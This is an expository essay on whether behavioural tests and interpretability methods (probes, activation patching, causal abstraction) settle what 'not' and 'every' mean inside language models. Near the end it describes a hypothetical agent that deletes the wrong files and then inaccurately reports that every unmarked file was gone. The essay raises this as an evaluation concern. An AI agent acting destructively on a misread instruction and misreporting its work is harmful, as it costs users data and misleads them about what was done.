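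A failure on doubly negated sentences may only mean that the sentences were too clumsy for the model to process correctly. If the model consistently failed to infer A from "not not A" but got other arguments right, its "not" might be intuitionistic. Inside the model, a researcher would check whether applying "not" a second time undoes the first. A model whose "not" only added a fixed amount to the activations would fail this check unless later layers corrected for it, because adding the same amount twice moves the activations further from where they began.

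**"Every" is unaffected by swaps.** The tester describes five people, four of whom signed, and asks whether everyone signed. The tester then changes which person didn't sign, keeps the rest of the description the same, and asks again. The answer should be "no" whether that person is Ana or the unnamed photographer, and whether the text mentions them first or last. A reading of "every" that covered only Ana, Ben and Cleo would give "no" for Ana but "yes" for the photographer. Reading "every" as "most" or "at least two" would give "yes" every time, which is unaffected by swaps but wrong.

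As with the dots, a wrong "yes" counts only if the model has registered that someone did not sign and agrees that this person belongs to the group. A researcher can also patch the activations that record whether each person signed. When everyone else signed, changing one person's record from "signed" to "did not sign" should change the model's verdict on "Everyone signed" from yes to no, whoever that person is. If changing the photographer's record affected the model's answer to "Did the photographer sign?" but never its verdict on "Everyone signed", that would be evidence that the model's "everyone" leaves out the photographer.

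## What has been found inside models, and can it be read in more than one way?

To check whether a model applies a single operation for "not", researchers have to know which activations record that a clause is true. These activations aren't labelled, so researchers look for candidates by training a second program to read information from the model's activations. They then test a candidate by changing it and observing the effect on the model's answer.

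### Reading truth off the activations

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something about a sentence, such as whether it is true, from the model's activations. The simplest probes, called linear probes, multiply each activation by a fixed weight, add up the results and output "true" if the total is above a threshold.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A very flexible probe may have learned to work out the answer itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers tried to control for this, for example by weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

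Negation also makes probes harder to interpret. A probe trained only on sentences without negation, such as "The dot is red", may learn to detect whether the whole sentence is true, or only whether the dot is red. These always agree in the training sentences but always differ in "The dot is not red". A probe that detects only whether the dot is red would therefore get every negated sentence wrong.

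Training a linear probe on sentences with and without "not" makes the test more informative. Let c be 1 if the clause without "not" is true, and let n be 1 if the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of c and n is 1. If the activations recorded only c and n, a linear probe with weights a and b would give totals of a and b for the two true cases, and 0 and a + b for the two false ones. Both pairs add up to a + b, so the true cases cannot both be above the threshold while the false ones are both below it. If a linear probe succeeds on new sentences of both kinds, the model must already have combined the clause with "not".

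*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced a method that searches a model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. The method needs no labelled sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this method and a supervised one. They found that the probes from both methods generalized poorly, including to negated sentences.

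Even a version of the method that generalized well would be weak evidence about Carnap's problem, because the method assumes the standard truth table for "not" and so can't establish it. The search requires a sentence and its negation to have opposite values, so it rules out any direction that matches the combined valuation, on which "Ana signed" and "Ana did not sign" are both false.

### A toy network for "not"

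Activation patching can show whether a model uses the information found inside it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a small network that compares pairs of inputs. A simpler version of this network can judge sentences about a coloured dot.

The network has three inputs. Let d be 1 if the dot is red and 0 if it is blue, let w be 1 if the sentence contains "red" and 0 if it contains "blue", and let n be 1 if it contains "not". The network computes three hidden numbers:

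- h₁ = max(0, d − w)
- h₂ = max(0, w − d)
- h₃ = n

It then computes y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃| and answers "right" if y is 0 and "wrong" if y is 1.

| Picture | Sentence | h₁, h₂, h₃ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red dot | The dot is red. | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | right |
| red dot | The dot is not red. | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | wrong |
| blue dot | The dot is red. | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | wrong |
| blue dot | The dot is not red. | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | right |

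A researcher might propose that the network follows an algorithm that checks whether the dot's colour matches the colour word, then reverses the result if the sentence contains "not". The proposal needs a mapping from the network to the algorithm. In this case, h₁ and h₂ together represent the result of the comparison. The colours match if both are 0 and don't match if one of them is 1.

To test the proposal, the researcher runs the network on a red dot with "The dot is not red", and it answers "wrong". A second run, on a blue dot with "The dot is red", gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. The researcher inserts these two values into the first run and leaves h₃ at 1. Now y = |0 + 1 − 1| = 0, so the answer changes to "right". The algorithm predicts the same change, because reversing "no match" gives "right".

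With eight possible inputs, there are 64 ways to choose a first and a second run, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. The proportion of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy, which here is 100 per cent. In this research, such an algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

A rival algorithm gives the same eight answers. It first converts the sentence into the colour that would make it true, so "not red" becomes "blue", and then compares that colour with the dot. No behavioural test with red and blue dots can distinguish the two algorithms, but patching can. A red dot with "The dot is red" and a blue dot with "The dot is blue" both give the hidden numbers 0, 0, 0. If we set the intermediate colour to red in both cases, the rival should answer "right" for the red dot and "wrong" for the blue one. But the network's hidden numbers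 are the same in both cases and would still be the same after the change, so it would have to give the same answer to both.

The two algorithms give different answers when the dot is yellow. The first correctly classifies "The dot is not red" as true. The other checks for a blue dot, doesn't find one, and classifies the sentence as false.

### Patching GPT-2

Researchers usually don't know in advance which parts of a language model to patch, so they search. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Small, an early model small enough to search thoroughly. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in a negative expression, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and concentrated on sentences about abilities.

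They took the attention output at the last token of a sentence's plain opening and patched it into the negated opening, first for each layer and then for individual heads. They measured how each patch changed the probability of the next word. They also switched off the most influential heads by setting their output to zero.

The largest effects came from layers 4 to 6, especially from one head in layer 4 and one in layer 5. In two control tests, switching off randomly chosen heads had little effect, and replacing activations with their own stored values had none.

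It is harder to say what these heads do. Al Mofael and colleagues take the log-probability of a target word after the plain opening and subtract its log-probability after the negated one. They count a positive score as a failure to respond to negation. But if the negated opening is "Paris is not the capital of" and the target is "France", a model that responds correctly should make "France" less probable than after the plain opening, which gives a positive score. On sentences about capitals, the average score was 2.04, so negation made the target roughly eight times less probable if the logarithms are natural. Al Mofael and colleagues report a failure rate of 100 per cent for these sentences, but if the targets were true completions of the plain sentences, this result would mean that the model responded correctly every time.

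The same doubt affects the interventions. Switching off the main heads raised the score on the ability sentences. Al Mofael and colleagues conclude that this weakened the model's sensitivity to negation, but the reasoning about "France" implies that it strengthened that sensitivity. They later suggest that the heads bias the model towards affirmative statements, so removing them could help it take account of "not". That suggestion fits the second reading better than their own scoring.

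Another puzzle is that patching the main heads raised the average score on the ability sentences. The score was positive before any intervention, so a patch that made the negated run more like the plain one should have brought the two probabilities closer and lowered the score.

On a separate set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, switching off the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues propose that the heads amplify words such as "not" in these sentences, but a difference of 0.007 is weak evidence for this second role. The controls show that the heads affect the model's response to negation in the constructed sentences, but it is unclear whether they help or hinder it.

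### Six models that respond to "not" and still get it wrong

*How Language Models Process Negation* covers newer models and combines several methods. The researchers wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They chose one correct answer for each prompt, in this case "frog" for the positive prompt and "dog" for the negated one.

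They tested six open models of about seven billion parameters, in versions not yet trained to follow instructions. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right word a higher score than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" shifted the model's preference towards "dog" by any amount.

| Model | Correct on positive prompts (%) | Correct on negated prompts (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Correct on negated prompts with late attention switched off (%) |
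|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The researchers conclude from the high sensitivity that the models have some mechanism that processes negation correctly, but that another often overrides it. Sensitivity is weak evidence for this. Suppose "not" merely made a model less confident, shrinking every preference by a tenth. The model would still prefer "frog", but each pair in which it had preferred "frog" would count as sensitive. Its sensitivity would therefore equal its accuracy on positive prompts, and every sensitivity figure in the table is within four points of that accuracy.

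The researchers checked that the shift was larger for their chosen answers than for random pairs of words. A general loss of confidence could produce the same result, because a model has no consistent preference between random words for it to shrink. Accuracy on negated prompts is better evidence. If "not" only lowered confidence, the six models would get more than 90 per cent of these prompts wrong. They got about half of them right, so "not" often reverses their preference.

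The last column of the table supports the claim about a second mechanism. The researchers restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could draw only on itself and the first token, which carries no useful information. This raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models without further training. The restriction was less drastic than it sounds, because at the end of the prompt the models already gave 64 to 80 per cent of their attention to these two positions.

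Switching off the late attention heads left accuracy on positive prompts close to its usual level. It would have fallen further if the heads simply raised the score of "frog" on every prompt. The reported gain from switching them off is for each model's best layer, chosen on the same prompts, so it might be smaller on new ones. With the heads off, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

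Accuracy near 50 per cent could also mean that the models were guessing. To check, the researchers tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. A model that was only guessing would not have done worse than chance, so they infer that OLMo 2 acquired an early tendency to give the positive answer.

### From "not gas" to "solid"

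The researchers considered two ways a model might answer such a prompt. It could promote words for animals and suppress those for amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" and promote words that fit it. They looked for both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

A linear probe could tell from the activations at the word "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it, and was almost perfect by layer 4. However, the probe only detects the presence of the word "not" and doesn't measure whether the model treats any sentence as true.

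The researchers then traced how this information reaches the end of the prompt. They patched the attention output of a few neighbouring layers from the positive prompt into the negated run. They kept the attention patterns in the other layers fixed, so later heads could not shift to different words. If the model's preference changed from "dog" back to "frog", the patched layers had carried something the correct answer depended on. The middle layers mattered most. In Llama, switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, while switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy.

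To find out what the middle layers contribute, the researchers converted those layers' attention outputs directly into scores for words. The outputs promoted "solid" when the negated phrase was "gas", and "America" when it was "in Asia". A second language model searched the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers for words related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase, and found at least one for more than 80 per cent of prompts. For more than 30 per cent of prompts, it found words related to Y among the most suppressed words. The researchers conclude that the models use both methods and rely more on construction.

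With up to 90 promoted words per prompt, requiring only one related word is a lenient test. The researchers' instructions also allowed antonyms, incompatible categories and anything that strongly implies "not Y". In one example they gave the second model, "remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable". Repeating the search with unrelated phrases would show how many such matches arise by chance.

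They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into a small number of active features, to study later layers of Llama, where MLP neurons turn the attention output into an answer. They checked about 20 prompts by hand and found 13 features, across 8 of the prompts, that clearly promoted suitable answers. In the prompt about operating systems that are not open source, for example, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". In the other prompts, the features were uninterpretable or the tool had not captured enough of the activations.

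Even if we accept all of these matches, "solid" is only a contrary of "gas", because the standard meaning of "not gas" also covers liquids. Similarly, "America" as a rendering of "not in Asia" leaves out Africa and Europe. A model can correctly complete "A substance that is not a gas is a" with any one suitable word, so a contrary is enough. The rival algorithm for the toy network works in a similar way, replacing "not red" with "blue".

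Words such as "solid" may also be only the most visible part of a representation that covers liquids too. A tester could ask the model whether "Mercury is not a gas at room temperature" is true, and patch in the representation formed for "not a gas" in another prompt. If the model's answer depends on a representation that fits only solids, the model should wrongly answer that the sentence is false.

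In these experiments, the representation the model builds depends on which phrase is negated. But Yoon and colleagues found that models weaken retrieval of the original answer and promote a default alternative, without using the original answer to work out what to exclude. Both accounts may be correct, because one set of prompts negates a category such as "amphibian" and the other negates a question with a single correct answer.

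### Thousands of explanations for one small network

These accounts of negation assume that an explanation is right if it passes the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass. They trained networks so small that they could list all or nearly all of the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR also gives the truth value of a plain or negated sentence, with one input for whether the clause is true and the other for whether "not" is present.

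The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it, which are parts of the network that still give all the correct answers when everything else is removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

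Méloux and colleagues next started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that matched its steps. XOR can be computed as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", for example, or as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". They tested two candidate algorithms with swaps like those in the toy network. Both passed perfectly, with 159 ways in total to match them to the neurons.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models learn far more tasks and have a different design, so these counts may not apply to them. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear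 in larger models has to show why.

Many of these differences don't matter for the meaning of "not". The explanations all agree that the network computes XOR, but they describe different ways of computing it, just as two people may add the same numbers by different methods. A difference between two algorithms matters if they would give different answers to new inputs, as the two algorithms for coloured dots do for a yellow dot.

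### When the mapping does the work

An explanation of a network includes an algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. If the researcher can choose any mapping, the mapping itself may carry out a step that the network does not.

An example adapted from Geiger and colleagues shows how. Suppose a network computes two values directly from its inputs: T, which is 1 if the dot's colour matches the colour word, and V, the final answer, which it looks up in a memorized table. It never applies "not" to T. A researcher then defines a variable R, which is 1 if T and V differ. This happens exactly when the sentence contains "not". The answer can now be described as T, reversed whenever R is 1, so the network seems to follow the standard algorithm. This description also predicts the effects of interventions, as long as changing T while R stays the same counts as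 a single intervention, even though it means changing both T and V in the original network.

One way to block this trick is to require each variable in the algorithm to correspond to a separate group of neurons. R fails this requirement because it depends on T, which is already a variable. But networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore allow an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations.

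Sutter and colleagues prove that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof relies on further assumptions that they consider realistic. The most important is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so each layer contains enough information to identify the whole input. A complex enough map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, using this information to compute the value of each step and putting the values in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can translate the new combination of values into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires.

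The toy network doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its hidden numbers are 0, 0, 0 for both a red dot called "red" and a blue dot called "blue". That is why patching could exclude the rival algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models almost certainly satisfy the assumption before training and come close to it in practice. An unrestricted map could therefore make both algorithms for "not" fit a language model, provided both solve the task.

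Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They tried to match Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters to an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names occur and then chooses one. With a complex map, they achieved a near-perfect match even in untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

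### Limits on the mapping

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's coordinates but not compute much. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's own performance. This supports the restriction, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify it formally. Other researchers have found information that networks encode non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. A linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

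Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. This helps when one explanation needs an elaborate map and another doesn't. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a very different explanation. They also mention a stricter causal standard, which requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

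Testing on new inputs seems more promising. Sutter and colleagues found that a complex map matched the names it was trained on but failed on new ones. Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about what a network computes are best studied through generalization and prediction. For "not", researchers would fit the map on sentences about some subjects and test it on sentences about others. But the test inputs must differ from the training inputs in the relevant way. Some complex maps succeeded on unseen examples of the same kind as the training examples, and a map fitted to red and blue dots could pass on any number of new red and blue dots without showing which algorithm would handle a yellow one.

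Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Someone who only wants to stop a model from overlooking "not" may be satisfied with any account that shows which attention heads to switch off. This standard is less helpful for finding out what "not" means in the model, because two accounts can be equally useful for control and still differ on whether "not red" covers yellow.

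### Does Carnap's problem return?

Carnap's problem also arises inside a network, in a narrower form. The original problem is that fixing which arguments are valid doesn't settle the truth values of sentences. In a network, the computation is fixed, and the only open question is which activations stand for truth.

One minor ambiguity comes from the choice of labels. Suppose a neuron is active only when both of its inputs are active. It computes "and" if "active" stands for true, but "or" if "active" stands for false, because then its output is false only when both inputs are false. Méloux and colleagues set such relabellings aside by convention. A researcher who wants to know which word a component implements can't ignore them, but can usually work out the right labels by tracing how the activations affect the model's answers. If making the neuron active moves the model towards accepting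 a sentence, "active" probably stands for true.

Carnap's combined valuation is harder to exclude. A model told that exactly one of Ana and Ben signed could store two numbers for each sentence. The first is 1 if the sentence is true when only Ana signed, and the second is 1 if it is true when only Ben signed. "Ana signed" gets (1, 0). "Not" changes each 1 to 0 and each 0 to 1, so "Ana did not sign" gets (0, 1). "Or" gives 1 wherever at least one of its parts has 1, so "Ana signed or Ana did not sign" gets (1, 1). The model accepts a sentence with (1, 1), denies one with (0, 0), and otherwise answers "unknown".

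Patching could confirm every step of this. If a researcher replaced (1, 0) with (0, 0) before the model applied "not", the negated sentence would get (1, 1) and the model would accept it. The result could also rule out the idea that "not" works on a single truth value, where only (1, 1) counts as true. In that case (1, 0) and (0, 0) would both be false, so their negations would have the same truth value, but here they differ.

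Two readings remain, as they did when sentences stood for sets of worlds. The model may be like the host with the smudged guest book, for whom one of the two cases is actual, or like the speaker who counts a sentence as true only when both numbers are 1. Every sentence has the same pair of numbers on both readings, and "not" is the same operation, so both predict the same result for every patch. To choose between them, a researcher would need evidence from outside this mechanism, such as how the model treats a fact that was hidden and later revealed.

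## Does it matter if tests leave the meaning open?

Researchers who have traced a model's whole computation may still not know whether the model treats unsettled sentences as already true or false. Whether this should worry an evaluator depends partly on what the model is used for and partly on what gives a word its meaning, which philosophers dispute.

### Meaning as a role in reasoning

The philosopher Robert Brandom identifies the meaning of a sentence with its role in reasoning. He describes this role in terms of norms, such as what speakers commit themselves to by asserting the sentence and what would entitle them to assert it. On this view, a sentence has no further truth conditions that its role could leave open, so Carnap's problem doesn't show that anything is missing from its meaning.

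Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's view suits language models, which produce text without referring to an external world. They reject the rival view that meaning consists in truth conditions. They say that truth for a language model is relative to its training data, so the rival view would make the model's output meaningless, which they find counterintuitive.

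This argument is weak. Someone who learned all their geography from an unreliable atlas would still say things that are true or false. Arai and Tsugawa concede that their argument depends on the theory of truth it assumes. They propose a theory for language models on which truth is a matter of consensus, and they allow that a model's output could have truth conditions on such a theory.

Even on Brandom's view, a perfect benchmark score would not show that a model understands the whole meaning of "not", because a word's role includes more than the arguments in a benchmark. The host with the smudged guest book and the speaker who thinks nothing settles who signed draw the same conclusions from the same premises. But they disagree about whether "The card is red" was true before anyone turned the card over. If answering such questions is part of the practice of giving reasons, the two speakers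 reason differently, and an inference test does not detect the difference.

### Rules that fix truth conditions

Moderate inferentialists accept truth conditions and claim that the rules of inference determine them. Murzi and Topey hold that speakers' dispositions to treat the rules for a logical word as valid determine what the word contributes to the truth of sentences. They point out that, unlike many philosophical views, theirs can be tested, because logicians know both the rules and the standard truth conditions and can check whether the rules determine those truth conditions.

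The check fails with the ordinary list of valid arguments, so moderate inferentialists need a richer account of the rules. Murzi and Topey rely on local validity and open-endedness, while Baldwin and Brîncuş prefer rules for "every" that have infinitely many premises. If either account is right, some pattern of reasoning fixes the standard meanings, but an evaluator would still have to show that the model reasons that way.

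### Meaning as a relation to the world

Other philosophers tie meaning to what words refer to or what makes sentences true. For them, a perfect inference score would not be enough to show that a model understands the words. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes the debate about language models in terms of inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world.

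| Who defends the position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle; Bender and Koller | no | no |
| Piantadosi and Hill | yes | no |
| Pavlick; Søgaard in earlier work | yes | yes, because the model's concepts are arranged like those of other representations of the world |
| Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen | yes | yes, because the model's words come from human use |
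| Butlin; Mollo and Millière | yes | only for chatbots, which learn from human feedback |
| Søgaard (2025) | yes | yes, through both arrangement and human use |

Søgaard suspects that defenders of the first position really hold the second, because models draw inferences about new text and are too small to have memorized all their training data. He also objects to the view that only chatbots can refer to things. If a model were already so good that feedback training left it unchanged, the versions before and after training would be identical, yet on that view only the later one would refer to anything.

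This debate is mostly about words such as "dog" and "Shakespeare". "Not" doesn't refer to an object, so its connection to the world has to come through the truth of whole sentences. The arrangement of a model's concepts may not provide that connection. Søgaard's evidence is that these arrangements are similar enough across languages for researchers to extract a bilingual dictionary without translated examples. But the standard valuations and Carnap's combined valuation respect the same valid arguments, so matching two systems by their valid arguments would not distinguish those valuations.

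Human use is a more promising source of meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a page about Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, because it comes from a word that an author wrote. They extend this to new sentences, such as the one a program produces by replacing "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because it preserves the structure of the original. They suggest that a language model's new sentences can inherit meaning too, if the model's output is intelligible because its training text was.

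On this account, the "not" in a model's output has its standard meaning because the people who wrote the training text used it that way. But this could be true even of a model that fails every test of negation, just as "not" has its standard meaning in a photocopied safety manual. Evaluators usually want to know what the model can do, and they can't learn that from where its words came from.

### The best explanation of behaviour

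As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious or have any particular internal component. *The Price of Inscrutability* describes similar approaches to the meanings of words. For Donald Davidson, an interpreter looks for the overall theory that best explains the speakers' behaviour, while David Lewis explains meaning through a community's conventions of truthfulness and trust.

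This approach favours the standard readings by default. An interpreter who takes "everyone" to leave out the photographer has to specify that exception, and the exception explains nothing if the speaker's behaviour never reflects it.

However, the default needs support from something besides behaviour. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops an argument that Lewis had sketched. In its example, Karl sees banknotes out of reach on one end of a seesaw and hits the other end so that they fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in a normal world. Another is that he believes the world is normal only within a few hundred miles of him, and wants to be rich in a world like that. Both explain what he does, and the same change seems to work in explanations of his other actions.

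Williams shows that the argument depends on its underlying theory of rational choice. Lewis responded by adding the constraint that some contents are more eligible than others to be what a person thinks. The same constraint could justify preferring the standard meaning of "every". Karl is a person, so the puzzle gives no reason to be more suspicious of models than of people.

### Do people fare any better?

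People also learn "not" and "every" from a finite number of examples, and Kripke's argument applies to their words too. If we still take people's words to have their standard meanings, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

Whether the comparison holds depends on why we trust the standard reading of people's words:

- **Simplicity.** The standard reading is the simplest one that fits what people do. This reason applies equally to a model that behaves in the same way.
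- **Shared language.** People learn words from a community that corrects their mistakes. A model learns from the community's text and often from people's ratings of its answers, so this reason applies in part.
- **Evidence beyond inference.** We see people use "not" to reject false descriptions, follow instructions and report what is missing. For a model, the tester has to collect this evidence.
- **Similar minds.** We expect other people to extend a word to new cases much as we would. This reason is weak for models, whose mistakes can be very unlike ours. CLIP's scores on negative captions, far below chance, would be astonishing in an English-speaking adult.

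The comparison with people therefore defeats the argument that models can't mean "not" in the standard way because inference leaves its meaning open. But it doesn't justify treating the same score as the same evidence for a model and a person. When a student passes a logic exam, the examiner already knows from ordinary conversation that the student uses "not" normally, whereas an evaluator who has only a model's exam score lacks that background.

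### What next-word prediction could teach

A model's training text might supply some of the missing evidence, because what people write depends partly on what their words mean. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of texts can be used to work out which sentences follow from which.

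Their simplest proof assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a third of speakers believe that only Ana signed, a third that only Ben signed, and a third that both did. The only sentences are "Ana signed", "Ben signed" and "Ana or Ben signed", and each speaker says two of them, possibly the same one twice.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability (%) |
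|---|---|---|
| Ana signed | Ana or Ben signed | 12.0 |
| Ana signed | Ana signed | 12.0 |
| Ana or Ben signed | Ana signed | 12.0 |
| Ana or Ben signed | Ana or Ben signed | 20.4 |

Speakers who have just said "Ana signed" are as likely to add "Ana or Ben signed" as to repeat themselves, because everyone who believes the first sentence believes the second. Speakers who have just said "Ana or Ben signed" are less likely to add "Ana signed" than to repeat themselves, because some of them believe that only Ben signed. In general, one sentence entails another exactly when speakers who have just said the first are as likely to add the second as to repeat the first.

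Real speakers don't choose at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who try to be informative and brief. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops. Each side compares adding y with stopping. If x entails y, saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice.

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exact. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences that aren't in its training data, but training does little to teach it how likely people are to repeat themselves word for word, because they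 rarely do.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, which are now several generations old. It detected entailment better than chance on general collections of sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Sentences that followed from the previous one tended to be more probable than the theory predicted. The reversed test also worked better for "all" and "some", while the original worked better for "and" and "or". A researcher therefore needs some examples with known entailments to tell which way to read the score.

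The reversal may occur because people write redundantly. In six kinds of text, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. If speakers always avoided redundancy, fewer than one in ten thousand sentences would do so. Merrill and colleagues suggest that, to explain something, people often state what already follows from what they have said.

Even if the test worked perfectly, it would recover only the consequence relation, and Carnap's problem arises even when that relation is fully known. The proof for random speakers doesn't assume that their beliefs obey the truth tables. Adding speakers like the uncertain host, who accepts "Ana or Ben signed" but neither half, would change the probabilities but not which pairs of sentences pass the test.

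A more general theorem in the 2022 paper could go further. Merrill and colleagues prove that text probabilities encode any relation between meanings, provided that for any two candidate interpretations, some text is more probable under one than under the other. They think this condition is uncontroversial, because meaning influences what people say. But whether it holds for the two readings of "not" is the question here. People do write things like "The coin has landed, but we haven't looked", which the host would be more likely to say than the speaker who thinks nothing settles the matter. So the training text may well contain evidence for the standard reading. But the theorem provides no method for extracting that evidence, and doesn't show that any particular model has learned the standard reading.

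### Deleting every file that is not marked

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer. Suppose a user discusses two files with an agent and then tells it, "Delete every file in the folder that is not marked." The folder also contains two files nobody has mentioned.

| File | Marked? | Mentioned? | Standard reading | "Every" covers only mentioned files | Agent ignores "not" |
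|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report | yes | yes | keep | keep | delete |
| draft | no | yes | delete | delete | keep |
| backup | no | no | delete | keep | keep |
| photo | yes | no | keep | keep | delete |

An agent with the non-standard reading of "every" would keep the backup and then report that every unmarked file was gone. It could do this even if it answered every inference question correctly. The mistake would be serious if the law required the user to erase the data in the backup.

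Ignoring "not" would be worse, because the agent would delete both files that the user wanted to keep. This mistake is also more likely, since models have repeatedly overlooked negation in tests.

In practice, an agent would probably begin by listing the folder's contents. Every listed file would have a name in the text, and the two readings of "every" would give the same result for all of them. The readings could still differ on files the listing omits, such as hidden ones. A person might also wonder whether the instruction covers hidden files, so the user should say whether it does. If the agent writes a program to delete the files, the programming language determines which files it deletes, and someone can check the code before it runs.

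The non-standard reading of "not" makes less difference. Suppose an agent can't read the record of whether a file is marked. An agent like the host thinks the file either is marked or isn't, but doesn't know which. An agent like the other speaker thinks neither is true yet. Neither agent accepts "This file is not marked", so neither has grounds to delete it. But the first agent has a reason to look for the answer elsewhere, because it thinks there is one.

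A third agent might mistake a weak "no" for a denial, treating "I can't find a mark" as "There is no mark" and deleting the file. A tester can check for this error by leaving some records blank and seeing whether the agent asks before deleting anything.

### Checking the steps of a proof

Suppose a model checks proofs by deciding whether each step follows from the premises and earlier steps. The same steps are valid under every interpretation that Carnap's problem leaves open, so the choice between interpretations never changes the model's verdict. Conventional proof-checking software compares the form of each step with the forms that the rules allow, without interpreting "not".

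People who rely on a model's proof can give its words their standard meanings, whatever the words mean in the model. If the premises are true under those meanings and every step is valid, the conclusion is also true under them. The model can still do harm by accepting an invalid step, but inference tests are designed to measure such errors.

The interpretation matters again if the model also has to check the premises. Suppose a proof that a machine is safe begins with "Every sensor has passed inspection". A model that checked only the sensors named in the safety report might accept this premise even if an unnamed sensor had failed. Every step of the proof could then be valid but the conclusion false. The same risk arises when a model translates an English safety requirement into a formula, because a valid proof of the wrong formula doesn't show that the machine meets the requirement.

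### What an evaluator may write

Evaluators can report results without settling the philosophical dispute. They can describe what the model did in terms all sides accept and say what remains open.

| Evidence | What the evaluator may write if the results are good | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference score | "The model correctly judged what follows in 98 per cent of these arguments with 'not' and 'every'." | Whether the words have their standard truth conditions |
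| Denial results | "Given the relevant facts, the model accepted exactly one of each sentence and its negation." | Whether it treats unsettled sentences as already true or false |
| Truth-judgement results | "In these scenes and records, the model's verdicts matched the standard truth conditions." | How it judges other kinds of scene and facts that nobody has established |
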